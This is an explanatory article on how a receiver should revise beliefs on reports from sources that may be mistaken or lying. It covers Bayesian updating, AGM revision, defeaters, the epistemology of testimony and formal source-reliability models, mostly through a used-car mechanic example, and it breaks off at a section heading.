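# Belief revision on information from possibly deceptive sources

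## What does it mean to revise beliefs on someone's word?

Belief revision is the process by which an agent changes what it believes when new information arrives. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have studied it as a distinct subject since the mid-1980s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Much of their work leaves out where the information comes from and deals only with how to fit it into the agent's existing beliefs. But information often comes from a person, an instrument or a program that may be mistaken or lying. The agent that hears a claim is the receiver, whatever makes the claim is the source, and one claim from one source is a report.

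A buyer looking at a used car estimates from its age and mileage that the probability of a faulty gearbox is 0.2. She asks a mechanic to look at the car, and he tells her that the gearbox is faulty. He may be honest and good at his job, honest but bad at it, or paid by a rival dealer to put her off.

The mechanic's competence is his ability to tell a faulty gearbox from a sound one, and his sincerity is whether he says what he believes. He can have one without the other. Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, made much the same distinction between distrusting an agent's knowledge and distrusting its honesty. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* covers both doubts in one formal scheme, where a source's information may be irrelevant and the source may also lie. The mechanic's reliability, which depends on both his competence and his sincerity, is how closely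 his reports match the truth, whatever the cause of his errors.

### Errors, lies and misleading truths

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies by telling someone else something he believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement itself may be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement was true. Similarly, a paid mechanic who thinks the gearbox is fine but reports a fault has lied, even if the gearbox is about to fail. An honest mechanic who says something false because he misread a noise has not lied.

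A source can also mislead on purpose by saying something true, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls a palter. A mechanic who found nothing wrong with a gearbox may still tell the buyer, "I have seen a lot of these gearboxes fail," to frighten her, and the statement may be perfectly true. Some philosophers count this as lying too. The label matters less to the receiver than what she can catch by checking the statement. A check can expose a false statement, whether it is a mistake or a lie, but a palter passes because it is true.

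These cases differ in what the speaker believes and intends, and in the state of the gearbox. The buyer cannot observe any of this directly, and she asked because she could not judge the gearbox herself. The honest expert, the honest bungler and the liar can all say the same sentence in the same tone, so she learns for certain only that this man said these words. She has to infer everything else from what she knows about him and about cars.

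### Probabilities and the likelihood ratio

One way to represent her beliefs is to give each claim a probability. Bayes' rule then fixes how a report should change it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the mechanic reports a fault in 90 of every 100 faulty gearboxes and in 30 of every 100 sound ones. The ratio is 90/30, or 3. The buyer's odds of a fault are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 before the report and 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 after it, so her probability of a fault rises from 0.2 to 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. She should still think the gearbox is slightly more likely to be sound than faulty.

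The 30 false alarms include both honest mistakes and lies, but the mixture makes no difference to this calculation. It starts to matter when she learns something about the mechanic, because an incompetent mechanic may err in either direction, while a paid one's errors tend to favour whoever pays him. Even if she suspects him of inventing faults, she has good reason to believe him when he finds none. By the same figures, he passes 10 of 100 faulty gearboxes and 70 of 100 sound ones, so a report of no fault has a likelihood ratio of 1/7 and would lower the probability of a fault to about 0.03.

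A mechanic who reports a fault in every car has a likelihood ratio of 1, so his report is no evidence about whether a particular car has a fault. If the ratio is below 1, the source is anti-reliable, and his report is evidence for the opposite of what he says. This assumes the ratio is known, which it seldom is. Some models treat the source's reliability as unknown.

The calculation also depends on what the buyer counts as her evidence. If she updated on "the gearbox is faulty", the probability would go to 1. She updated instead on "the mechanic said that the gearbox is faulty". The computer scientists Friedman and Halpern make the same distinction for instruments in *Belief Revision*: an unreliable sensor's reading can be a perfectly reliable observation, as long as the model keeps the reading separate from the state of the world that the sensor measures.

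### Belief sets and AGM revision

The other way of representing belief doesn't use numbers. The agent believes some sentences and not others, and the sentences it believes make up its belief set. Logicians assume that a belief set contains all the logical consequences of its members. This is an idealisation, but it is easier to accept on the philosopher Isaac Levi's reading, in which the set contains what someone is committed to believing rather than what she actually believes.

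A state is a complete description of the world as far as the chosen facts go. If the buyer cares about the gearbox (sound or faulty) and the paint (original or new), there are four states. She also ranks them by plausibility. Say the ranking, from the most plausible down, is

1. sound gearbox, original paint
2. faulty gearbox, original paint; and, level with it, sound gearbox, new paint
3. faulty gearbox, new paint

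She believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked states, so she currently believes that the gearbox is sound and the paint is original.

AGM revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, is the standard theory of how such a set should change. The receiver considers the most plausible states in which the report is true and believes whatever holds in all of them. When the mechanic reports a fault, the most plausible faulty state is the one with original paint. The buyer therefore stops believing that the gearbox is sound but keeps her belief about the paint, which the report gave her no reason to drop. The original theory consists of postulates rather than rankings, but *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* (Booth and Hunter, 2018) notes that a ranking of this kind characterises every AGM revision operator. The theory also includes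 expansion, which adds a sentence and removes nothing, and contraction, which removes a sentence without adding its negation.

One of the postulates, Success, requires that K∗p, the result of revising belief set K by the sentence p, always contains p. This is hard to accept when the information comes from someone who may be lying. The buyer who reached 0.43 by Bayes' rule now has to believe outright that the gearbox is faulty, on the word of a man she has just met. If a second mechanic then tells her that the gearbox is sound, she has to believe that instead, so a liar can deceive her just by speaking last.

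Friedman and Halpern offer a reading on which Success is reasonable. If the belief set holds what the agent accepts as true, and she revises by p only once she has accepted p, then p belongs in the result. But an agent can observe something without accepting what it suggests. Their example is a scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster, drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa, and sees them land together. She will probably not abandon her theory after one trial. On this reading, AGM revision starts only after acceptance, so it leaves out the hard part, which is how the buyer decides whether to accept what the mechanic told her.

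Alternatively, she can keep Success and change the input, as in the probabilistic case. The states then also record whether the mechanic is honest or paid, and she revises by "the mechanic said that the gearbox is faulty". Success now does no harm, because he certainly said it. She will believe the gearbox is faulty only if an honest mechanic with a faulty gearbox is more plausible to her than a paid one with a sound gearbox. The drawback is that her ranking has to cover how sources behave as well as the condition of cars. *Belief revision with unreliable observations*, by Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, develops a semantics for revision with noisy observations for much this reason.

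Many logicians have instead dropped Success. Their theories are called non-prioritised revision, and the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) presents them as a fundamental challenge to the classical framework.

### What a receiver can do with a report

Once acceptance is optional, the receiver has several courses open. The probabilities in the table all start from the buyer's 0.2.

| Response | In probabilities | In the logic |
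|---|---|---|
| Accept | A ratio of 100 gives about 0.96 | AGM revision by the report |
| Discount | A ratio of 3 gives about 0.43 | The claim becomes more plausible, perhaps without becoming a belief |
| Ignore | A ratio of 1 leaves 0.2 | The belief set stays as it was |
| Accept in part | The report moves only some of what it asserts | Revision by something weaker that follows from the report |
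| Believe the opposite | A ratio of 1/3 gives about 0.08 | Revision by the negation of the report |

Discounting is natural with probabilities but awkward with belief sets, which have no degrees of belief. The closest equivalent is an operation that the logicians Konieczny and Pino Pérez call improvement. It moves the states where the claim is true up the plausibility ranking. This may not be enough to make the claim a belief, but a later report can then do so.

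The best-known model of a receiver who ignores some information is credibility-limited revision. The receiver marks some sentences as credible, revises by those as usual, and ignores the rest. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) studies a version in which she ignores inputs that would destabilise her beliefs. This approach is weak against deception because credibility depends on the sentence, not the speaker. A paid mechanic lying about an old car would report a faulty gearbox, which is entirely credible, rather than a missing engine. Filtering by content therefore blocks absurd claims, including the occasional true one, but lets plausible lies through.

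Accepting part of a report is called selective revision. Before revising, the receiver replaces the report with a weaker sentence that follows from it. If a mechanic says that the gearbox is faulty and the paint is new, a buyer who trusts the mechanic on gearboxes but not on paint revises only by the claim that the gearbox is faulty. Booth and Hunter derive the weaker sentence from a trust partition, which records which states the receiver trusts the source to tell apart. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) applies selective acceptance to belief update, the related theory of how a receiver adjusts beliefs when the world itself has changed.

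Believing the opposite requires the most of the receiver, because she has to think both that the mechanic can tell a good gearbox from a bad one and that he intends to mislead her. Distrusting his motives is not enough, since a mechanic who reports a fault whatever he finds gives her no evidence either way. Selective revision cannot produce this response, because a report never implies its own negation unless it contradicts itself.

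### Undercutting defeaters

Suppose the buyer, now at 0.43, discovers that the rival dealer pays this mechanic to report a fault in every car she might buy elsewhere. This isn't evidence about the gearbox, but it means the mechanic would have reported a fault either way, so the report's ratio is 1 and she goes back to 0.2. Epistemologists, following John Pollock, call evidence of this kind an undercutting defeater. It removes the support that a reason gave for a claim without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), a man tells you that his name is Fritz. Evidence that he is a pathological liar undercuts his testimony, and a credible witness who tells you that his name is Leopold rebuts it. A defeater can itself be defeated. If you learn that an enemy invented the story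 about the lying, you have your original reason back.

The two kinds can lead to the same probability but call for different responses to later news. If the buyer had not heard of the payment, but had heard a second, independent mechanic call the gearbox sound, with a ratio of 1/3 for a fault, she would also have gone from 0.43 to 0.2. If she then learned of the payment to the first mechanic, that mechanic's word would no longer offset the second's, and she should drop to about 0.08.

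Unlike the undercutter above, real ones are often also evidence about the claim itself. If the dealer pays only for reports on sound cars, because buyers will reject faulty ones without his help, then the payment is evidence that the gearbox is sound, and the probability of a fault should fall below 0.2. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that one piece of evidence can in principle undercut and rebut at once.

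Plain AGM revision handles undercutting badly. Suppose the buyer believes the car has a fault and has no opinion on whether anyone paid the mechanic. The sentence "someone paid him to report a fault" contradicts nothing she believes, and another postulate, Vacuity, requires her to add any such sentence without giving anything up. She now believes in the bribe and still believes in the fault, even though she had only his word for it. Her belief set doesn't record why she believes a claim. If she had started out believing that nobody paid him, the news would contradict a belief, and she could give up her belief in the fault as well, but only if her ranking of states already linked the two.

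Philosophers disagree about whether the receiver must know what her belief rests on. McGrath examines an objection to Pollock from the philosopher Scott Sturgeon, who describes a milk taster who thinks that she judges by taste. In McGrath's version, she actually judges by smell alone, and then gets misleading evidence that she is hallucinating smells. By Pollock's definition, this undercuts her belief that the milk is fine, because it gives her reason to doubt the experience she relied on. Sturgeon thinks she remains justified, since as far as she knows smell had nothing to do with it. He concludes that an undercutter works only together with a belief about where one's belief came from. McGrath replies that Pollock's account needs no such further belief when someone infers a claim from a premise, such as "the mechanic told me so", but he agrees that the account is in trouble when the belief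 is not inferred from anything. He uses this difference to argue that people have less immediate justification from testimony than philosophers commonly think. This would mean that a hearer often relies on premises about the speaker even when she seems simply to take his word.

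## Do we need evidence that a speaker is reliable before believing them?

If a hearer's belief often rests on premises about the speaker, as McGrath argues, she may need evidence for those premises. Philosophers have debated this since the eighteenth century under the heading of testimony, which for them means any case of one person telling another something, in court or not. Suppose nobody recommended the mechanic to the buyer, she has no record of his past work, and she has no particular reason to suspect him. Is she justified in believing that the gearbox is faulty because he says so?

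Reductionists think we do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, they hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker's testimony is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason to think that what the speaker says is false or unlikely. Non-reductionists require only the second condition, so they think a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless she has such a reason.

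### Hume, Fricker and the need for reasons

David Hume gave an early, clear statement of reductionism in 1748. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he traced our confidence in witnesses to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". On this view, a hearer perceives what someone tells her, remembers that people have usually been right about such things, and infers that this person is probably right too. Her justification comes entirely from perception, memory and inference, so testimony reduces to them.

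One reason to ask more of hearers, given by the philosopher Paul Faulkner, is that people can lie, whereas the objects we see and hear cannot. Christopher Green replies that deception can affect perception as well. A seller who packs a worn gearbox with sawdust to quieten it deceives the buyer's ears, yet few philosophers would say that the buyer needs evidence of honest dealing before she may trust her hearing. Peter Graham adds that if free choice made speakers unpredictable, reductionists would have a problem too, because a hearer could then never have good grounds for expecting honesty. These replies show that the possibility of lying doesn't by itself settle whether hearers need evidence of reliability, but they leave open whether lies are common enough in a given setting to call for more care.

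Hume's inference needs a premise about past reliability, and it is not obvious where the hearer gets it. Global reductionists say she needs reasons to think testimony in general is reliable. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has enough first-hand evidence for this. To confirm what Alice told her, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly to check Bill, so her checking goes in a circle or never ends. Nor can she personally check much of what people have told her about history or medicine. It is also doubtful that the reliability of testimony in general is worth measuring, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics.

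Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that the prospects for vindicating testimony as a whole look hopeless, because infants acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting people. But she argues that the buyer only needs evidence that this mechanic is trustworthy in making this statement, and that hearers can sometimes get such evidence.

As a first approximation, Fricker takes "the mechanic is trustworthy" to mean that if he were to say the gearbox is faulty, it would be. Apart from special cases, whether this holds depends on the man himself, including his character and circumstances. It isn't enough that the conditional "if he says the gearbox is faulty, then it is faulty" is true. If the buyer drains the oil and finds broken gear teeth, she knows that the gearbox is faulty and therefore that this conditional is true, but she has learned nothing about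 the mechanic. Checking a single claim is therefore different from trusting the person who made it, although many such checks add up to a track record, which does support trusting him.

Whether the buyer has enough evidence depends on how independent it must be. Nearly everything she knows about garages, commissions and used-car dealers is something she heard or read. If her reasons must not rest on testimony at any point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation requires, local reductionism faces much of the same shortage of evidence that defeated the global version. Fricker's own statement of her claim requires only independent evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, meaning evidence that doesn't already assume it. The buyer can meet this condition with what she has heard from other people, but the reduction is then incomplete, since her reasons for trusting one person rest on having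 trusted others.

### Arguments for default trust

Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust is a natural faculty, which works before we have any evidence about speakers. If trust came from reasoning and experience, he said, it would grow as they do, but it is strongest in children, and experience limits it. His modern followers compare testimony with perception, which we also rely on without first proving it reliable.

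Fricker sets out a negative argument for the default view, which she goes on to attack:

1. People can and often do gain knowledge from testimony.
2. Hearers cannot, generally speaking, get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge from testimony only if hearers have a presumptive right to trust any speaker.
4. So hearers have such a right.

She accepts that people gain knowledge from testimony, but denies that independent confirmation is unavailable. In her view, it seems unavailable only because philosophers confuse confirming that one speaker is reliable with confirming that testimony in general is reliable. This is a good answer to the argument as it stands, but it shows only that confirmation is sometimes possible, not how often hearers ordinarily have it.

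Coady also argued positively, from what it takes to understand a language:

1. Imagine a community whose members make reports that have no regular connection with the facts.
2. An outsider can learn what their words mean only by matching what they say to the circumstances in which they say it.
3. In this community she would find no match, so she could not learn what the words meant, or even that they were reports.
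4. So wherever we can recognise and understand reports, a good many of them must fit the facts.

Even if Coady's argument is right, it concerns reports on the whole. "Gearbox" and "faulty" would keep their meanings if every mechanic lied to customers, as long as mechanics used the words honestly among themselves. The argument therefore rules out universal deception but does little to help the buyer decide whether to trust this trade or this man.

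Tyler Burge's argument, in *Content Preservation* (1993), applies to each message separately:

1. A message that the hearer can understand is, on the face of it, the product of a rational source.
2. A rational source is, on the face of it, a source of truth, because presenting the truth is one of the functions of reason.
3. So the hearer is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to.

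Burge answers the objection that lying can be rational for the liar by arguing that a lie serves the speaker's special interests at the expense of reason's general function, and so departs from the normal case. On his view, the hearer may presume that she is in the normal case until something suggests otherwise. This presumption seems fair for someone asking the time, but weaker in a trade where special interests are normal. Burge calls the hearer's status an entitlement and reserves "justification" for cases in which she is aware of it. Fricker states that no argument from the nature of language establishes a presumptive right to trust, though she doesn't argue for this in *Against Gullibility*.

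### Children, strangers and the alien notebook

A three-year-old has confirmed very few of her parents' reports, yet it would be odd to say that she isn't justified in believing them. This is a problem for both local and global reductionists. Fricker later proposed that adults need positive reasons but children in the developmental phase do not. This fits the cases, but Fricker thereby concedes that testimony can justify beliefs without supporting reasons, at least for a while. A reductionist has to explain why the requirement starts later. One explanation is that an adult knows about lying and incompetence, and can no longer reasonably ignore them. Fricker says that any competent speaker of a language knows too much about how assertions go wrong to want to trust people in the way the default view allows.

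Strangers are a harder case for local reductionism. Suppose a traveller in a new country asks someone on the street for directions, and he tells her that her hotel is three blocks away. She knows almost nothing about him, but most people would say she is justified in believing him. Tim Kenyon defends local reductionism by replying that the situation can give a hearer reason to believe a speaker she knows little about. For instance, directions are easy to get right, and a passer-by has little to gain from misleading her. If this counts as evidence, reductionists can agree that the traveller's belief is justified. The same kind of evidence is a reason to doubt the mechanic, who may well gain from what he says.

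The default view, by contrast, seems to permit too much. Fricker calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a hearer who sees aliens drop a notebook containing a report, apparently in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The hearer has no evidence against the report, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens are sincere or that they mean by these words what we do. Lackey thinks it would be irrational to believe the report.

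Some defenders of the default view think the notebook may be believed. Green compares the case to perception. Someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and seems to see objects through a window, but the window might be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without first ruling out the screen, it is unclear why she may not believe the notebook. The parallel isn't exact, because she has a lifetime's experience of windows and none of aliens, but a reductionist who relies on that difference has to explain why past experience should be required in one case and not in the other.

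Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer the gullibility charge by adding a requirement to the default view. A hearer needs no positive reasons to believe a speaker, but she must be sensitive to signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. Another of Lackey's cases shows why this matters. Quinn, who is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin tells him, hears truthfully from Kevin that Kevin is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no evidence against this, but he would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. It seems wrong to say that Quinn knows Kevin is moving. Fricker disputes that a view with a duty to monitor speakers still counts as the default view, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this part of the disagreement may be about the label.

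Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research on lie detection that monitoring speakers for signs of untrustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If so, Fricker overstates both the benefits of monitoring and the harm of going without it. This would also weaken Goldberg and Henderson's view, which relies on hearers noticing warning signs. But the argument mainly counts against judging speakers by their behaviour. A buyer who finds a dealer's cheque in the mechanic's office has reason to distrust the mechanic however he behaves.

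### Lackey's view and the speaker's share

Lackey thinks both sides are wrong to rest justification entirely on either the speaker or the hearer. In her hybrid account, the speaker must actually be a reliable reporter, and the hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make it not irrational to rely on the speaker. These reasons can be weak because the speaker's reliability also contributes to the justification. In the notebook case, the hearer's belief is unjustified because she has no positive reasons at all, while a child or a traveller may have the few that are needed.

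The speaker's part is to make reliable reports, which she can do without believing them. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches her pupils what the textbooks say about it. The pupils can apparently learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. In the terms used for the mechanic, she is reliable on this subject but not sincere.

If justification requires anything from the speaker, the hearer may be unable to tell whether she is justified. Suppose two buyers have equally good reasons to trust their mechanics, but one mechanic is honest and the other is a skilled liar. Only the first buyer is justified, though both have noticed the same things. This may be the right verdict on their beliefs, but it can't guide either buyer, because each can act only on her own reasons. *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* makes a related claim about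 knowledge, arguing against Faulkner that the speaker's trustworthiness, rather than the hearer's attitude of trust, solves the problem of relying on someone who might deceive. This doesn't settle how a hearer should revise her beliefs, since she has to choose a response before she knows which sort of source she has.

### When a motive to lie counts as a reason for doubt

Because both sides accept defeaters, they agree about many cases. If the buyer learns that a rival dealer pays the mechanic to report faults, both sides agree that she should stop relying on his word. If she has seen him diagnose twenty gearboxes correctly, with no sign of a payment, they agree that she may believe him. They disagree when she knows nothing relevant. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, suggests that the default view permits her to trust the speaker, while reductionism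 forbids it without positive reasons. A buyer who waits for a second opinion therefore breaks neither rule.

Complete ignorance of this kind is rare among adults. The buyer knows that she is in a garage, that repairs cost money, and that people sometimes pay for convenient opinions. How far apart the two views are depends on whether these general facts count as a defeater. If the mere possibility of a motive counts, the hearer has a reason to doubt almost every commercial speaker and needs evidence to answer that doubt. The default view then requires much the same of a hearer in a garage as reductionism does, and the two views differ only where nobody stands to gain.

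If only specific evidence, such as proof of a payment, counts as a defeater, the default view keeps its distinctive advice but becomes easy to exploit. A competent liar hides his payment, so the hearer is most likely to lack a defeater when she most needs one. *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* treats the gullibility charge as a worry that default trust is too unreliable, which is a useful way to look at the choice. The right threshold depends on how often speakers in a given setting lie and how much true information a suspicious hearer would lose. Relying on mechanics' reports might be justified if there are ten honest mechanics for every paid one, but not if the numbers are equal. Neither philosophical view provides these rates, so the hearer has to get them from somewhere else.

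### Which rule serves a community?

Another approach is to compare rules by simulation. Mayo-Wilson models a scientific community as a network of researchers, each of whom studies one question, such as whether the red pill works. A researcher's data may mislead her for a while, but her method is certain to settle on the right answer eventually. Neighbours who study the same pill share their data. Neighbours who study different pills can exchange only verdicts, so each researcher must take others' word about every pill but her own. Mayo-Wilson compares six simple rules for doing this and notes that no philosopher has endorsed any of them.

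| Rule | Whose verdict a researcher adopts on a pill she doesn't study | Does everyone end up right if nobody mishears? |
|---|---|---|
| Reidian | A random neighbour's | Yes |
| Majoritarian Reidian | The majority of her neighbours' | No |
| E-truster | A random expert neighbour's, or any neighbour's if she has no expert | Yes |
| Majoritarian e-truster | The majority of her expert neighbours', or of all neighbours' if she has no expert | No |
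| Proximitist | That of the neighbour with the shortest path to an expert | Yes |
| Majoritarian proximitist | The majority of her nearest-to-expert neighbours' | Yes |

Asking a random neighbour works because the experts eventually settle on the truth, and their verdict always has some chance of spreading through the whole network. Once everyone holds the true belief, nobody can pick up a false one. Polling the majority can fail because members of a tightly connected group that shares a false belief keep finding that most of the people they poll agree with them.

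Mayo-Wilson simulated roughly 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 researchers with five specialities, dropping any that were not connected. The four successful rules also showed no significant difference in speed, except on easy questions, where Reidians were slower. On hard questions, discovering the answer takes so much longer than spreading it that the rule for spreading it hardly matters.

This changes when researchers sometimes misunderstand each other. With any fixed chance of miscommunication, no rule that relies on a limited memory can guarantee that everyone ends up permanently right, since there is always a chance that someone has misheard everything they remember. Instead, the six rules settle at different error rates. Reidians err most on average, followed by e-trusters, proximitists and majoritarian proximitists, so it helps to consider who is close to an expert. Proximity matters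 because errors accumulate with each retelling, as in the game of Chinese whispers. If each retelling reverses a yes-or-no verdict one time in ten, the verdict is correct 90% of the time after one step, 82% after two and about 76% after three. Communities in which specialists talk mostly to each other make discoveries faster but pass them on to outsiders less accurately. Mayo-Wilson notes that Kevin Zollman found a similar trade-off between speed and reliability in a different model.

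These results seem to favour default trust when communication is good and some attention to expertise when it is not. However, they cover only honest error, because nobody in Mayo-Wilson's network lies. One neighbour who always gave the wrong verdict would break the guarantee for Reidians, because someone could return to the false belief even after everyone else had the truth.

Zollman's *Modeling the Social Consequences of Testimonial Norms* (2015) simulates people choosing whom to trust from many possible testifiers. In many plausible situations, those who don't try to judge reliability do better than those who seek out more reliable testifiers. This defends credulity by its results, whether or not a hearer is justified in believing a particular speaker.

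Judging reliability can go wrong even when everyone's past accuracy is public. Huang's *Track Records* simulates agents who estimate the bias of a coin from their own tosses and, in one version of the model, from the opinions of others. Every agent's record of predictions is public. The agents differ in how accurately they process evidence, how much weight they give to others' opinions, and how many informants they use, ranging from the top 5% to the top half of the community by past accuracy. Communities that listened to the agents with the best records ended up less accurate than communities that ranked their members but ignored their advice, because the agents who listened settled too early on the opinions of a few. Being sought after as an informant was also a poorer sign of accuracy in the communities that listened.

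Douven and Kriegeskorte, in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, are more optimistic. Their simulated agents, whose judgements come from a large dataset of people's probability estimates, gradually give more weight to peers who outperform them. The communities learn to defer to better performers, and learn faster when agents share reputations. Their results may differ from Huang's partly because her agents change the same opinions they use to rank each other, so an early leader's mistakes spread to agents who might have corrected them.

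A good track record protects listeners less against a dishonest speaker than against an incompetent one. A dishonest mechanic can diagnose most cars correctly, earn a reputation for accuracy, and lie only about the few that someone pays him to declare unsafe.

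## How far should one report from a doubtful source move a belief?

A reputation takes time to build, and the buyer usually has a single report from a mechanic she has never met. When she raised her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.43, she assumed a likelihood ratio of 3. In practice she has to estimate that figure from how reliable she thinks he is, and what he says is part of her evidence about that. If he told her something very implausible, such as that the car had never had an engine, she would trust him less, and if he told her something she already half believed, she might trust him more. She therefore has to revise her beliefs about the gearbox and the mechanic at the same time. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent Bayesian models of how to do this.

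### A perfect source or a random one

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the simpler model in 2003. In it, a mechanic is either perfectly reliable, reporting a fault exactly when there is one, or a randomiser, who reports a fault with probability *a* whatever the state of the gearbox. The model is meant to capture what the buyer can work out, though hardly any real mechanic fits either description. If she knows nothing about how a bad mechanic reaches his answers, she may as well treat them as unrelated to the truth. The model then represents intermediate degrees of reliability by her uncertainty about which kind of mechanic she has met.

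Let *h* be her probability that the gearbox is faulty and *r* her trust in the mechanic, meaning her probability that he is reliable. Suppose *h* is 0.2, and *r* and *a* are both 0.5. In the model, the state of the gearbox and the mechanic's reliability are independent, so she can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of each combination, then update by hand.

| Gearbox and mechanic | Before | Chance he says "faulty" | After one such report | After two |
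|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, reliable | 0.10 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Faulty, randomiser | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sound, reliable | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, randomiser | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

She multiplies each starting probability by the chance that he would say "faulty" in that case, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The row with a sound gearbox and a reliable mechanic drops out, because that mechanic would not have reported a fault. The two faulty rows now add up to 0.43, and the two reliable rows to 0.29. Her belief in the fault has more than doubled, while her trust in the man who told her about it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.29. In general:

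new *h* = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / ( *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*a* )

new *r* = *hr* / ( *hr* + (1 − *r*)*a* )

The formula for *h* in the main text of Merdes and colleagues has misplaced brackets, so readers should use the version in their appendix.

Her new belief is the same as with a fixed ratio of 3, because *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* is 0.75 and (1 − *r*)*a* is 0.25. The model also lowers her trust in the mechanic. She thought the gearbox was probably sound and expected a reliable mechanic to find nothing wrong, so a report of a fault is more likely to have come from a randomiser. By the second formula, trust rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if it is smaller.

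The value of *a* can also represent bias. Suppose the seller recommended the mechanic, and the buyer thinks an unreliable mechanic recommended by the seller would report a fault only one time in ten. If he reports one, her belief rises to 0.73 and her trust to 0.67. If a rival dealer recommended him, and she thinks an unreliable mechanic would report a fault nine times in ten, the same report raises her belief only to 0.35 and lowers her trust to 0.18. Someone who speaks against his apparent interest is therefore much more persuasive, as most people would expect. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a more recent network model of political sources, separates bias from expertise explicitly.

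The assumption of independence is reasonable for most claims. Merdes and colleagues point out that whether vaccines cause autism has no influence on the character of the person who says they do. But the assumption fails with the dealer who pays only for reports on sound cars, so the buyer has to start with different numbers in the table.

A more serious limitation is that the model has no liars, in the sense of sources who know the truth and say the opposite. The worst source it allows reports at random, so its reports are not evidence for or against what they claim.

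### Sources that are usually wrong

*A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) presents Laputa, a simulation program that Olsson developed with Staffan Angere, in which agents can suspect a source of lying. A source's reliability in Laputa is the probability *x* that what it says is true. A source with an *x* of 1 always tells the truth, one with 0.5 is no more accurate than a coin toss, and one with 0 is always wrong. Any source with an *x* below 0.5 is anti-reliable. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann 2005) points out that an always-wrong source is as useful as a perfect one to somebody who knows it is always wrong.

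The receiver doesn't know *x*, so she spreads her belief over all its possible values. Her trust is the mean of this distribution, *M*. A report then changes her belief in the claim as follows:

new *h* = *Mh* / ( *Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*) )

The likelihood ratio is *M*/(1 − *M*). She also reweights each possible reliability *x* by the probability that a source that reliable would have made the report, *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*).

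A common starting point is the Beta(2,1) distribution, which has a mean of 2/3. It gives more weight to honest sources but leaves some room for liars. If the buyer starts there with *h* at 0.2, the ratio is 2 and a report of a fault raises her belief to 0.33, which is also her probability that the mechanic told the truth. Her mean trust should be 0.75 if he did and 0.5 if he didn't. The weighted average is 0.58, so her trust has again fallen while her belief has risen.

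Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, derive general rules from the formulas. A report makes the receiver more confident of the claim if *M* is above one half, and leaves her belief unchanged if *M* is exactly one half. If *M* is below one half, the report makes her less confident, because *M*/(1 − *M*) is less than 1. For example, a buyer whose trust has fallen to 0.4 lowers her probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.14 when she hears that the gearbox is faulty. The receiver's trust rises if she already thought the claim more likely true than false, and falls if she thought it more likely false.

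Merdes and colleagues think it is a problem that two buyers can hear the same words and revise their beliefs in opposite directions merely because one started with a trust of 0.55 and the other with 0.45. Bayesian theory does not determine which starting level of trust was right.

The model also assumes that a source is as likely to be right when the claim is true as when it is false. Olsson defends this assumption for practices such as asking a friend or lying, but concedes that many medical tests violate it. The mechanic paid to report a fault in every car also violates it, and his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. A buyer who uses Olsson's model and catches him in several false alarms will conclude that he is anti-reliable, and will treat his next report of a fault as evidence that the gearbox is sound. The Bovens–Hartmann model, with *a* set to 1, handles the mechanic better, though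 it cannot represent a liar who always says the opposite of what is true.

### When the same source reports again

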